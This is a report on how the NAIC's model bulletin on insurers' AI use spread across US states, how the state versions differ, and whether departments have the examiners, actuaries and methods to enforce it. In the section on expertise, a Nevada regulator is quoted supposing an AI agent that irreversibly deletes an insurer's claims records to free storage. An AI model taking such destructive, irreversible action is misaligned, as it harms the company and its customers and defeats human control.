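# Copied rules without examiners: how template laws and AI safety policies spread faster than the capacity to enforce them

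## What is a template rule, and what does it take to enforce one?

A template rule is a rule that one body drafts for many jurisdictions or organisations to adopt, with or without changes. US insurance regulation relies heavily on such texts, since each state regulates insurance for itself and many insurers operate in several states. US commercial law also relies on them, and the safety policies that AI companies publish have come to resemble one another in a similar way. Adopting a text is easy, but finding out whether anyone obeys it takes trained staff, money and access to records, which a state does not get by copying the text.

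On 18 March 2025 the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance issued *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), which told every insurer in the state that the office expected them to keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the standard-setting body of US state insurance regulators, had adopted the text in December 2023 as a model bulletin, NAIC (2023), with a blank for the state's name and brackets for citations to its statutes. Wisconsin filled these in and changed little else. The bulletin lists records that examiners may ask an insurer for, including inventories of its predictive models, test results and contracts with AI vendors. Enforcement requires staff at the Wisconsin office to request these records, understand them and decide whether the insurer has broken the law.

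### Who writes templates, and what force they have

The NAIC's governing members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories, according to the NAIC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The association cannot bind any of those states. Its most significant template is the model act, a draft statute or regulation. Under the procedure in use since 2007 (NAIC, 2023), a subject qualifies only if it calls for a national minimum standard or for uniformity, and only if the association will commit significant staff time to supporting adoption. Regulators then have a little over a year at most to draft the text, and they hold public meetings during that time. Both the responsible committee and the full membership must approve it by a two-thirds vote. A commissioner who votes yes promises resources to implement the model in their own state, and the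 association aims for adoption in a majority of states within three years. The procedure is rigorous about adoption, but it does not require anyone to show that the states can examine insurers for compliance.

A model act binds nobody until a state enacts it, at which point it becomes ordinary state law. According to *What Is an Insurance Model Law*, from the insurance publisher IRMI, several are never introduced as bills. Legislators may amend those that are.

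NCOIL, an association of state legislators who deal with insurance, competes with the NAIC by drafting its own models, and small differences in wording can matter. Under NCOIL's *Market Conduct Model* (2025), regulators who analyse the market look for insurers whose practices depart materially from state law. Washington State's wider definition also covers practices that depart significantly from the norm or may put customers at risk, so an analyst there can look into an insurer before anyone has identified a breach.

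A model bulletin has less legal force than a model law. A commissioner issues one to explain how the department reads existing law, and no legislature votes on it. The AI bulletin is neither a model law nor a model regulation, as a note on the legal site JD Supra points out. Regulators "expect" an AI programme but accept that an insurer may show its compliance by other means. So the lack of a written programme is probably not a violation in itself. The examiner has to tie it to the state's unfair trade practices statute, its rating law or some other act with a penalty attached.

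The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts uniform laws for every US state to enact in the same words. Once a state enacts one, it has the same force as any other statute. Much of this law governs dealings between private parties, who can sue each other over a breach without an examiner having to notice it first.

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. It fits the definition of a template only loosely, because no central body drafted a master copy and the company that signs a policy can usually rewrite it. On its own, the policy has roughly the force of a public promise, but some legislatures now require companies by statute to have one, usually called a "framework".

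### What enforcement consists of

Washington is a useful example because it already had a detailed statute on checking insurers when it issued the AI bulletin in April 2024. The statute, the Washington State Legislature's *Market Conduct Oversight* (2023), dates mostly from 2007 and governs market conduct examinations, in which a regulator inspects how an insurer treats its customers rather than whether it is solvent.

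The commissioner needs access to insurers to enforce anything, and on paper Washington's commissioner has broad power to get it. Examiners have a right of access to an insurer's books, records, employees and directors during business hours. Many insurers depend on vendors' models, and they must give examiners the details of those models on request. The commissioner can also subpoena documents and question people under oath.

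An insurance department can use records only if it has people who can interpret them. Market conduct staff made up 4.3% of insurance department employees nationwide in 2020, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021), though states also hire contractors. Washington's commissioner may hire outside specialists, but may not pay them more than 125% of the examiner rates in NAIC guidelines without showing that this is too little. It is unclear whether the capped rate would attract a machine-learning specialist.

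The examiners also need an agreed standard for telling a pass from a fail. For ordinary insurance work they have one. Under many states' unfair practices laws, an insurer commits a violation only if it does something often enough to indicate "a general business practice". Under the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* (2017 edition), errors in more than 7% of claims, or in more than 10% of other transactions, create a presumption against the company. Neither threshold helps much with an AI system. An examiner can see a late payment in a single file, but a pricing model that treats one group of customers worse may leave every file looking normal, so the examiner has to compare customers with each other. The handbook gives the example of a declined homeowner whose application matches an accepted one, except that the house is in a ZIP code with many minority residents. The NAIC tells examiners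 they will have to be "fairly innovative" to find such cases.

Enforcement also requires a penalty and someone willing to impose it. The NAIC lists restitution, fines, cease-and-desist orders and the loss of a licence among the options. But the law in several places steers commissioners towards something milder. Washington's commissioner must normally choose the least intrusive and most cost-effective action that will protect consumers, and must give the insurer a reasonable chance to put things right before going further. The statute published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes requires the commissioner to attempt an informal resolution of any alleged violation, which can be a private reprimand. There are decent reasons for this, since most errors are honest and examinations cost money, but a department can therefore have every power it needs and seldom use the strongest ones.

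### A market conduct examination, step by step

The sequence below comes from the NAIC's handbook, with Washington's deadlines.

An examination begins with choosing the insurer. Analysts look at complaints, market share, earlier examinations and insurers' annual market conduct statements, and they use an NAIC scoring tool to help rank companies. If one stands out, the department may write to it, interview its managers, send written questions or review its procedures. That often settles the matter. If it doesn't, staff write a memorandum that justifies an examination and sets out its scope, cost and likely length.

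The insurer normally gets at least 60 days' notice. The exception is a "no-knock" examination, which the department uses when it fears that a company would destroy or fabricate evidence. In Washington, the examiners also meet the insurer's coordinator at least 30 days before they start, unless both sides agree otherwise.

Next the insurer hands over data in a standard format, such as a list of every claim it closed during the review period. The examiners check that the list is complete, if possible by comparing it with the company's financial statement, and draw a random sample of files. They test each file against the law, checking, for example, how many days passed between the claim and the company's first contact with the claimant. For each apparent violation, they send the company a form called a "crit" sheet, on which it must explain the error or admit it.

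A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Five errors in fifty files is a rate of 10%, which is above the benchmark for claims, but the true rate could be between about 3% and 22% at 95% confidence. The NAIC therefore uses the first sample only as a screen. If the results do not rule out a rate above the benchmark, examiners must draw a second, larger sample before they can state the rate.

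After reviewing the files, the examiners discuss their findings with the insurer at an exit meeting and write a report. Washington's commissioner has 60 days to produce it. The insurer sees the report before the department makes it public, and can demand a hearing. The commissioner then issues an order that adopts the report, sends the examiners back for more evidence, or calls an investigatory hearing. An order adopting the report can direct the insurer to cure any violation, and the insurer can appeal. Each of the insurer's directors is sent a copy of the adopted report at home or at a private email address, presumably so that none can deny knowing about the findings.

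This method is also a template. Washington's commissioner adopted the NAIC handbook as it stood in July 2007 "or as later amended", in a rule headed *Procedures manuals* in the Washington State Legislature's published code. If the NAIC adds a chapter on AI, Washington's examiners can use it in the next examination they open without any further vote, but they will still need somebody who can apply it.

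### Form, substance and the four steps

Jurisdictions or firms converge on form when they end up with the same text, offices or documents, and regulated firms converge on substance when they come to behave alike in the ways the text requires. Two insurers can have identical AI programmes, yet when a model fails a bias test, one withdraws it while the other files the result and keeps using the model. The NAIC's *Model Laws* credits the association's models with having "largely harmonized" the legal framework of insurance regulation across the states. That claim is about form and may well be right, but it doesn't establish whether insurers in different states treat their customers alike.

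Four steps separate a copied text from changed behaviour, and they serve as the yardstick for every case that follows:

1. Text adopted: the state or company has formally taken on the rule.
2. Capacity to check: somebody has the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to find and correct violations, and a standard to test against.
3. Checks carried out: that somebody has opened examinations, finished them and acted on the results.
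4. Conduct changed: firms do something that they would not have done without the rule.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list. Adoption is public record, but counts can overstate it. On its map of the AI bulletin, NAIC (2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as adopters on 1 May 2026, but warns that it has not judged whether each text has all the elements of the model. Budgets and staff lists give some evidence of capacity. Checks are harder to count because much of the work is confidential. Washington's commissioner, for example, may withhold an examination report from the public for as long as he or she thinks advisable. A low number of published orders can therefore mean few examinations or many confidential ones. To show that conduct changed, a researcher needs data on what firms did before the rule, or on similar firms it does not cover, and such data seldom exist.

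The AI bulletin itself passed the first step well before the second. Alaska issued its version on 1 February 2024. In its report for 2025, the NAIC conceded that regulators had "historically lacked AI-specific guidelines" for analysing companies, and described a set of questionnaires, then called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, that it would pilot in 2026. In the meantime, Alaska's examiners could ask an insurer for its AI records, but they had no common method for judging the answers.

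None of this proves that insurers in Alaska ignored the bulletin. Firms often obey rules even when nobody checks. Policyholders may sue an insurer that denies claims because of a faulty model, whatever the regulator does. The insurer may also worry about its reputation, since a newspaper can report on a biased model without an examination. Large customers, such as employers buying health cover for their staff, can ask about AI controls before they sign.

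Fear of a later examination probably matters too, and the texts reinforce it somewhat. The NAIC advises insurers in its model bulletin to plan their record-keeping around the list of what examiners may request. In Washington, the commissioner must consider a company's efforts to find, report and fix its own problems, and may lower a fine because of them. Examinations also cover past conduct, over a period that the department chooses. An insurer that kept no record of how it tested a model in 2025 would struggle to reconstruct one for an examiner in 2028, so its compliance officer has good reason to keep records now, even in a state that has not yet trained anyone to request them.

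## What does the AI bulletin for insurers require, and how alike are the states' versions?

Such a compliance officer keeps records that follow a nine-page bulletin, which the NAIC adopted on 4 December 2023. Its four parts cover the laws behind it, definitions, what regulators expect of insurers, and what examiners may request. Very little of it is new. The NAIC wrote it to "remind" insurers that the same statutes apply whether they use AI or a clerk to make a decision.

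### The laws underneath and the definitions

The NAIC's bulletin cites five areas of existing law. Unfair trade practices acts prohibit unfair or deceptive dealing, and claims settlement acts set standards for how insurers investigate and settle claims. Governance disclosure acts require insurers to report on their governance. Rating laws forbid property and casualty rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and market conduct laws let the state's insurance department investigate insurers. The NAIC has a model law for each area, so a commissioner who adopts the bulletin issues a template that refers to other templates. The bulletin's force therefore depends on what the state's legislature has enacted.

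Insurers discriminate all the time, for example by charging risky drivers more. A difference in price is "unfairly discriminatory" when it does not match a difference in risk, or when it is based on a characteristic that the law protects, such as race.

The bulletin then defines ten terms. An "AI System" is any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs that influence decisions. This definition is broad enough to include some fairly old statistical methods. Draft examination questions from NAIC (2026) show that in August 2026 regulators were still working out how to count generalised linear models, a common technique for estimating, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident.

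The bulletin's most important definition is "Adverse Consumer Outcome", a decision that harms a customer in a way that violates insurance standards. A pricing model that raises premiums in poor neighbourhoods doesn't meet this definition if no law forbids it. Insurers should design their whole AI programme to reduce the risk of adverse outcomes, which in effect means preventing breaches of laws that already bound them. The NAIC also measures potential harm by the severity of its economic impact on the customer. This is an odd measure for health insurance, where a model that wrongly refuses someone an operation can damage their health as well as their finances.

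The bulletin deliberately leaves "bias" undefined. *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) describes the argument over the word. Regulators had removed it from the definitions, but it still appeared in five places. A trade association for mutual insurers objected that its use created a standard with no basis in the laws the bulletin cites. Birny Birnbaum, who runs the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, proposed "unfair discrimination" instead. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, leaned towards deleting the word because regulators did not agree on what it meant. The committee sent the text on for adoption, and the final version kept the word in all five places. Iowa abstained from the committee's vote but adopted the bulletin eleven months later.

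### What insurers have to do

The firmest statement in the third part is that decisions governed by insurance law must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tool the insurer used. The NAIC presents this as a requirement of existing law. Nearly everything else is an expectation or something weaker.

Senior managers who answer to the board should be in charge of the written AI programme. The programme should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, and in each part of the business, from marketing to fraud detection. It should also include a process for telling customers that AI is in use. Insurers may use an outside framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

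The insurer "should consider" governance matters such as committees, chains of command, staff training and the independence of decision-makers at each stage. The wording is a little firmer for risk controls, which "should address" the quality and origin of data, inventories of predictive models, and model drift, the decline in a model's performance as new data diverge from its training data.

The bulletin's wording is weakest on testing for discrimination. Insurers should validate their models and retest them as necessary, for example by comparing a model's performance during development with its performance after launch, or by measuring it against expert review. These tests mainly measure accuracy, and a model can be accurate on average and still overcharge a small group of customers. The NAIC only "encourages" tests for that problem. It doesn't specify a metric, a sample size or how large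 a gap between groups should make an insurer stop using a model. Risk controls should also address "bias analysis", but the NAIC doesn't define bias, so the insurer can largely decide what the analysis involves.

The insurer also decides how much control its systems need, based on its own assessment of the risk they pose to customers. It considers how serious the decisions are, how far humans take part in them, how well it can explain the results and how much it relies on vendors. This is sensible for a small company whose only AI system sorts incoming letters. But if an examiner thinks an insurer has rated its claims model too low, the bulletin has no scale to support the objection. Regulators were developing a four-level scale in the spring of 2026 (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*).

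A separate part of the bulletin says an insurer should investigate a vendor, and the vendor's data or system, before relying on them. The contract should give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available". The insurer remains responsible for the decision either way, so an insurer with little bargaining power may have to answer for a model it has no right to inspect. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told regulators in August 2026 that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls.

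The fourth part lists what examiners may request. They can ask which AI systems the insurer's programme leaves out and for evidence that its oversight committees actually operate. If they are investigating a particular model, they can ask where the data came from, which techniques and thresholds the insurer used, and how it tested for drift. They can ask all of this even if the insurer has no written programme. The NAIC closes by saying that it does not mean to prescribe specific documentation, so a missing record, like a missing programme, is probably not a violation in itself.

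### How far the bulletin spread

Twelve jurisdictions adopted the bulletin within six months, and nine more had followed by the end of 2024. Adoption then slowed, with Delaware, New Jersey and Wisconsin joining in early 2025 and Hawaii in December. The NAIC's map of May 2026 lists these 25 jurisdictions and no adoptions from 2026. Press reports from 2025 that mention "24 states" counted the District of Columbia and came before Hawaii's adoption.

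The map shows California, Colorado, New York and Texas with their own rules or guidance. Another 22 states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, have neither the bulletin nor rules or guidance of their own. North Dakota's chief examiner told colleagues in September 2025 that his department was working on its own version and only had to "get it in our language", Ross (2025) reported for S&P Global. The state was still missing from the map in May 2026.

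In April 2026, an NAIC representative said, in Hilton's paraphrase, that the adopting states had taken the bulletin "in full or in part". The map does not show how complete each state's version is, so finding out how alike they are requires reading them side by side.

### Four versions beside the model

New Jersey's Department of Banking and Insurance (2025) made almost no changes to the model. It listed six sets of property and casualty rating rules where the model has one blank, shortened a sentence about types of insurance, and replaced "Consistent therewith" with "Accordingly". The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance addressed its opening reminder to all entities it regulates, although it still expects only insurers to write a programme. It also dropped the model's references to property and casualty insurance, so its paragraph on rates covers insurance rates in general.

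Vermont's Department of Financial Regulation (2024) went further on rates and also listed its laws on health, life and long-term care insurance. It probably took the sentence from Connecticut, which had issued its bulletin about two weeks earlier. The wording matches closely, including a label, "Rating Laws", that Vermont introduces and never uses again. Vermont also kept the NAIC's next sentence, which makes insurers responsible for their casualty and property rates. A health insurer in Vermont therefore reads that health rating laws apply to it, and then that it is responsible for rates on two kinds of insurance it doesn't sell. The slip has little legal effect, since the health statutes apply regardless, but it suggests that the drafters were focused more on assembling a text than on working out what they would check.

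The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) differs most from the NAIC's version. The NAIC encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, while Connecticut says their programme "should specifically address" such testing. Connecticut also says insurers should address the listed governance items, which the NAIC only asks them to consider addressing, and it removes the word "economic" from the definition of potential harm. In one respect Connecticut's version is weaker, because it replaces the minimum standard that decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or capricious with the prohibitions on unfair practices and unfair rates. This wording is closer to the state's statutes, but an insurer could argue that it doesn't cover a decision that is merely inaccurate.

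| Text | Rates covered | Testing for bias | Yearly certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model, December 2023 | Property and casualty | Encouraged | No |
| Connecticut, February 2024 | Property, casualty, health and life | Programme should address it | Yes, for domestic insurers |
| Vermont, March 2024 | Property, casualty, health, life and long-term care | Encouraged | No |
| New Jersey, February 2025 | Property and casualty | Encouraged | No |
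| Wisconsin, March 2025 | Insurance rates in general | Encouraged | No |

Of these four states' additions, only the certification gives a regulator information without an examiner having to ask for it. Each insurer organised under Connecticut law has had to file one every year since September 2024. Companies from other states that sell insurance in Connecticut do not file it. The certification isn't very demanding. On the form, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, an officer confirms that the insurer has read the bulletin and ticks a box to say that it uses no relevant AI, has a programme, "is currently establishing" one, or complies by other means, which it must explain. The form has no space for the number of models or the results of any test. It also sets no date by which an insurer must finish establishing its programme, so an insurer could presumably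 tick "is currently establishing" every September.

Connecticut already had a certification under a 2022 notice on big data, which the bulletin replaced, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). The law firm wondered whether the switch meant a softer stance on data. So the state that changed the model most already had its own rule and kept part of it. Four texts out of 25 are a small sample, but the other three differ from the model mostly in their citations.

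### States that wrote their own rules

Colorado acted before the NAIC, with a binding regulation that took effect on 13 November 2023. It governs how insurers use customer data from outside sources, such as credit scores, and the models that rely on such data. It applied only to life insurers until the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car and health insurers from 15 October 2025.

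According to AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025), Colorado requires insurers to have a framework for determining whether their use of outside data may result in unfair discrimination, and the state's Division of Insurance sets the quantitative tests for detecting it. The NAIC's bulletin lets insurers decide whether to test and which tests to use.

Colorado also requires insurers to report on a schedule, although two legal commentaries differ on the details. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), car and health insurers had to send the Division a progress report by 1 December 2025 and a compliance report by 1 July 2026, with another every year after that. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) says they must make evidence available on request from July 2026. The difference matters for enforcement because the Division can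 see who has missed a fixed deadline, whereas evidence available on request is useful only if someone requests it. The regulation has a section headed "Reporting Requirements", which fits Faegre Drinker's account better, though both accounts could be true.

If Faegre Drinker is right, Colorado should by now have received two rounds of reports from car and health insurers. The deadlines don't show how many companies met them or whether the Division has penalised anyone. The regulation has a section on confidentiality, so outsiders may never see the reports.

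New York issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024 instead of adopting the NAIC's text. California relies on a bulletin from 2022 and Texas on one from 2020. On the NAIC's map, Colorado is the only one of the four states with a regulation. California may add to its bulletin. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state's insurance department is surveying insurers about how they use and govern AI, with answers due on 30 December 2026. The department will also hold a public workshop on 15 December, and will then decide whether customers need more safeguards.

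California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana joined the 2026 pilot of the NAIC's examination questions without having adopted the bulletin. A department does not need the bulletin to start checking insurers, because its powers come from older statutes.

### Does the bulletin add anything to "obey the law"?

Birnbaum thinks the bulletin adds very little. In his view, the NAIC spent years telling insurers what they already knew and never told them how to do it. Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, quotes him calling the bulletin "devoid of any actual guidance". His main complaint is about proxy discrimination, in which an insurer uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Credit history could be an example if it appears to predict claims mainly because it tracks race. The NAIC's 2020 AI principles had called on insurers to take active steps against this. In the bulletin,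 the NAIC recommends those principles as guidance, but its summary of them leaves out proxy discrimination.

Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner and the bulletin's main author, does not dispute the omission. She told Hilton that regulators fundamentally disagreed about the concept and that states would not have adopted a bulletin that tackled it. In 2023 she called the text "an interpretive bulletin", and she regards it as a first step towards more detailed rules. Her explanation is a fair answer to the charge of timidity, but it also concedes much of Birnbaum's point, because regulators won wide adoption by leaving out the question where a common standard would have been most useful.

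The bulletin does somewhat more than tell insurers to obey the law, though it is much more specific about paperwork than about outcomes. An insurer that follows it must know which models it has, where their data came from and who approved them. No unfair trade practices act explicitly requires this, and an examiner could hardly begin without such records.

This may also be why insurers find AI rules burdensome while consumer advocates find them empty. Faegre Drinker warned car and health insurers to expect "a significant compliance lift" in Colorado, on a fairly short timetable. Colorado's rule is stricter than the NAIC's bulletin, but in April 2026 both industry representatives and regulators said that putting the bulletin into practice would take more staff and training. An insurer with many models can do this work and still not know how large a difference between groups its regulator would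 accept.

It is also unclear how many insurers have put their AI procedures in writing. In August 2026, Ommen asked Imsirovic whether he was starting to see such documents. Imsirovic replied that he had not seen many and had learned mostly from conversation. The answer he heard most consistently about governance was that a human is in the loop. AM Best had no formal process for collecting the documents, so this is weak evidence that they don't exist. But by then, regulators in half the country had expected written programmes for well over a year.

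### The dispute over a model law

A model law would turn these expectations into duties in every state that enacted it. In the autumn of 2025, the commissioners disagreed about whether to draft one. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, described "a split in the NAIC membership", according to Ross. Colorado's Michael Conway said moving ahead was vital, starting with standard disclosures to customers, because other state bodies or the federal government would otherwise step in. Ommen thought this premature. He wanted regulators to use the bulletin and the new examination questions to learn what insurers were doing before writing anything tougher.

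Other officials had more practical concerns. The North Dakota examiner wanted an analysis of what a law could provide that the bulletin does not. Vermont's deputy commissioner, Mary Block, said that her department could already write disclosure rules under a general statute and had been debating whether to do so. She added that it would be "a lot easier" with a model to borrow from. Her remark suggests that the lack of a template can hold back a regulator who already has the power to act.

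Insurers were less divided. At a working group meeting in November 2025, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said industry representatives agreed that there was no need for a model law and preferred further guidance, according to minutes from NAIC (2025). Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, worried that waiting would delay specific rights, such as a customer's right to review and correct the data an insurer uses. The chair, Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania, answered that the group had not decided and that the pilot might reveal gaps for a model law to fill.

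Conway's fear of federal intervention soon looked reasonable. President Trump signed an executive order for a single national AI framework, and Ommen publicly defended the states' authority to supervise insurers' AI, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. But a model law needs a two-thirds vote, so a split like this may be enough to stop one. Meanwhile, the NAIC has been careful not to create new duties by other means. The August 2026 draft of the examination questions includes a note, printed twice, that questions about an insurer's AI programme do not create new requirements.

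## Do the states that adopted the bulletin have the examiners to enforce it?

In most states, a market conduct examiner at the insurance department would have to send those questions and judge the answers. The NAIC counted these examiners in its resources report for 2020, based mainly on a survey of every department. The figures are old, but they cover all the states using roughly the same definitions, so anyone can match them to the list of jurisdictions that have adopted the bulletin.

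### The sum

On 31 December 2020, insurance departments employed 207.5 market conduct examiners. (The half comes from people who split their time between market conduct and other work.) The 25 jurisdictions that have since adopted the bulletin employed 86 of them. Illinois had 12, Pennsylvania 10, Maryland and Washington eight each, and Connecticut, Michigan and North Carolina seven each. New Hampshire and New Jersey had six each, West Virginia five, Nebraska three, Delaware and Vermont two each, and Hawaii, Nevada and Rhode Island one each. The other nine had none: Alaska, Arkansas, the District of Columbia, Iowa, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Virginia and Wisconsin.

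California had 30.5 examiners, New York 27 and Missouri 26. None of the three has adopted the bulletin, and together they had 83.5 examiners, almost as many as the 25 adopters combined.

| Jurisdictions | Staff examiners | Staff analysts | Contract examiners | Jurisdictions with no staff examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 adopters | 86 | 70 | 22.1 | 9 |
| California, Missouri, New York | 83.5 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
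| 23 other states | 38 | 29 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 207.5 | 122 | 41.1 | 18 |

The states that adopted the bulletin had 3.4 examiners each on average, about twice as many as the 23 other states. Nine of those other states had no examiners either. A state's supply of examiners seems to have had little to do with whether it adopted the text. That isn't surprising, since a state can adopt a bulletin without a vote or budget from its legislature.

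### What the zeros mean

Insurers are still examined in some states with a zero in the examiner column. The table below lists the nine adopters without staff examiners. Its last column counts only examinations that the state led, including those that combined market conduct with solvency.

| Jurisdiction | Analysts | Contract examiners | Examinations completed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0 | 0 | 0 |
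| Arkansas | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| District of Columbia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Iowa | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Kentucky | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Massachusetts | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Oklahoma | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Virginia | 19 | 0 | 12 |
| Wisconsin | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Virginia completed 12 market conduct examinations with no examiners, more than the five that Pennsylvania completed with ten examiners. Virginia's 19 analysts presumably do what other states call examining. If they count as examiners, the adopters' total rises from 86 to 105. Arkansas reported no market conduct staff of any kind, but 11 of its 12 examinations were combined, so its 13 financial examiners probably did most of the examining.

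Alaska also reported no market conduct staff. Its department told the NAIC that it normally completes market conduct examinations, but that in 2020 it did not travel and concentrated on protecting consumers during the pandemic. Idaho, Minnesota and New Mexico also mentioned COVID-19 when explaining their figures, so the examination counts for that year are probably lower than usual.

Only Alaska and Arkansas had nobody by the most generous count, which includes analysts and contract examiners as well as staff examiners. The claim that "nine adopters had no examiners" is true of the job title but overstates the shortage of people.

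The figures may also be out of date, and current staffing could be higher or lower. Between 2016 and 2020, Pennsylvania's whole department grew by 43% and Kentucky's shrank by 15%, and changes of that size since then could alter the sum considerably. The NAIC's *Research & Actuarial Department* page lists an edition with 2025 data, due in August. That edition would be a much better basis for the calculation, because all 25 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin by the end of 2025.

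### How much a department can check

Departments completed 534 examinations with a market conduct component in 2020, or about two for each examiner, counting staff and contractors. The median adopter had two staff examiners, so at the national rate it would finish about four examinations a year. The average state or territory had more than 1,400 licensed insurers. Many belong to the same groups, and departments share some examinations, but departments will still not examine most insurers in any given year. A department therefore depends heavily on picking the right companies to examine.

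Departments also have lighter tools than examinations. Washington had eight examiners and a detailed statute, but in 2020 it completed no market conduct examinations. It completed 89 other market actions, a category that includes focused inquiries to a company. This fits the state's rule that the commissioner should normally choose the least intrusive action. Wisconsin completed one such market action, a survey of its 31 health care entities. A year earlier it had surveyed 1,692 companies. A survey can reach a whole market with very few staff, but it mostly collects what companies choose to say about themselves.

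Most examiners in state insurance departments work on solvency, which the NAIC describes as regulators' primary function. Departments employed nearly 1,300 financial examiners and analysts in 2020, about four times as many as worked on market conduct. The Wisconsin Legislature's 2023–25 budget paper *Financial and Market Regulation Positions* lists 51 financial examiners among the 57 permanent posts in the insurance office's financial regulation division. The bill under discussion would have added five more at entry level. This focus on solvency is hard to fault, because an insolvent insurer can't pay claims. But it means a department can employ plenty of examiners and still have few who look at how insurers treat their customers.

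A shortage of lawyers can also limit enforcement. Rhode Island told the NAIC that it took fewer market actions in 2020 because it had fewer lawyers, and the staffing tables list only one lawyer there. A department with so few lawyers might find a violation and still struggle to pursue it.

A lack of money does not fully explain the shortage. States collected $29 billion from the insurance industry in 2020, mostly for purposes other than regulation. They budgeted almost $1.7 billion for their insurance departments for fiscal 2022.

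New Hampshire shows that a small department can carry out more examinations when it fills its vacancies. According to PropertyCasualty360's *New Hampshire Insurance Department 2024 Annual Report* (2024), the state filled long-vacant posts and carried out its highest number of market conduct examinations in a decade during the year to June 2024. It also rebated insurers nearly $2.8 million of their assessments. The New Hampshire Insurance Department's *Annual Report* (2024) presents the year as record-setting and the department's approach as "pragmatic enforcement". The NAIC adopted the AI bulletin only halfway through that year, so the bulletin can't have contributed much to the increase.

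### Who could examine a model?

An examiner experienced in checking how quickly insurers answer letters may not know how to test a machine-learning model. The NAIC's staffing tables have no category for data scientists, and the nearest is "data personnel", within information technology. Departments reported 69.25 data personnel in 2020, including nine in the jurisdictions that later adopted the bulletin. Some may have had relevant skills, but the category could equally cover people who maintain databases.

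The number of actuaries is probably a better guide, since actuaries already review the statistics behind insurance rates. Departments had 259 non-supervisory actuaries on staff, 83 of them in the adopting jurisdictions. Nine adopters had none, although several hired actuaries under contract. Arkansas, Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin had neither a staff actuary nor a staff market conduct examiner. A department would probably have to pay a data scientist more than an ordinary examiner. Connecticut paid actuaries more than financial examiners in 2020, with salary ranges of about $109,000 to $149,000 and about $79,000 to $106,000 respectively.

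Headcounts can also understate a department's expertise when one official is especially knowledgeable. When the NAIC's AI working group met in August 2026, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada asked whether insurers were preparing for failures that threaten the whole company. He contrasted a chatbot that misleads a customer, which staff can correct, with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space. Nevada had one market conduct examiner in 2020. Its department can evidently ask an insurer better questions than one would expect from that headcount, though it may not be able to question many insurers.

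### The 2026 pilot

The NAIC has responded to the skills problem mainly by writing the questions centrally. It published a first draft in the summer of 2025 as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. By July 2026 regulators were calling it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a name that makes clearer that departments are meant to use it alongside their existing methods.

The pilot version had four exhibits. In the first, an insurer reports how many AI systems it has and what it uses them for, so that a department can decide whether it needs to ask for more. The second covers governance, and the third covers details of high-risk models, such as how the insurer tested them. The fourth covers the data that go into the models and where the insurer got them. An examiner who has never inspected an AI system can at least start from this reasonable list, but may still lack the knowledge to recognise a bad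 answer.

Twelve states have been piloting the questions since March 2026. Eight of them have adopted the bulletin: Connecticut, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The other four, California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana, have not. The remaining 17 adopters are not in the pilot. Four of the twelve pilot states (Florida, Iowa, Virginia and Wisconsin) had no staff market conduct examiners in 2020, although Florida had 11 analysts and completed 43 examinations.

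According to the August minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), some states added the questions to a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned. Those states had presumably chosen the company before considering AI, perhaps because it was due for an examination. Others sent the questions as a questionnaire outside the normal examination process. An examiner can ask for the records behind an answer on the spot, whereas a department that sends a questionnaire has to decide to follow up. Each state could also change the questions or add its own.

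The participating regulators met almost every week to compare experiences, and Florida's Nicole Crockett credited this collaboration with making the pilot effective. The collaboration may be one of the pilot's more useful results, since a state with one specialist can learn from eleven others. The regulators also sought the participating companies' views through a central survey, and the working group planned to use the written replies to revise the questions. Companies would be able to comment in person at public meetings in the autumn.

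The questions may also cover more models in future. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening the pilot's scope. In July the working group had heard from actuarial organisations about generalised linear models, an older statistical technique. A wide definition of AI makes it harder for an insurer to leave out a harmful model by calling it something else, but it also means the same number of examiners must read about more models, many of them routine.

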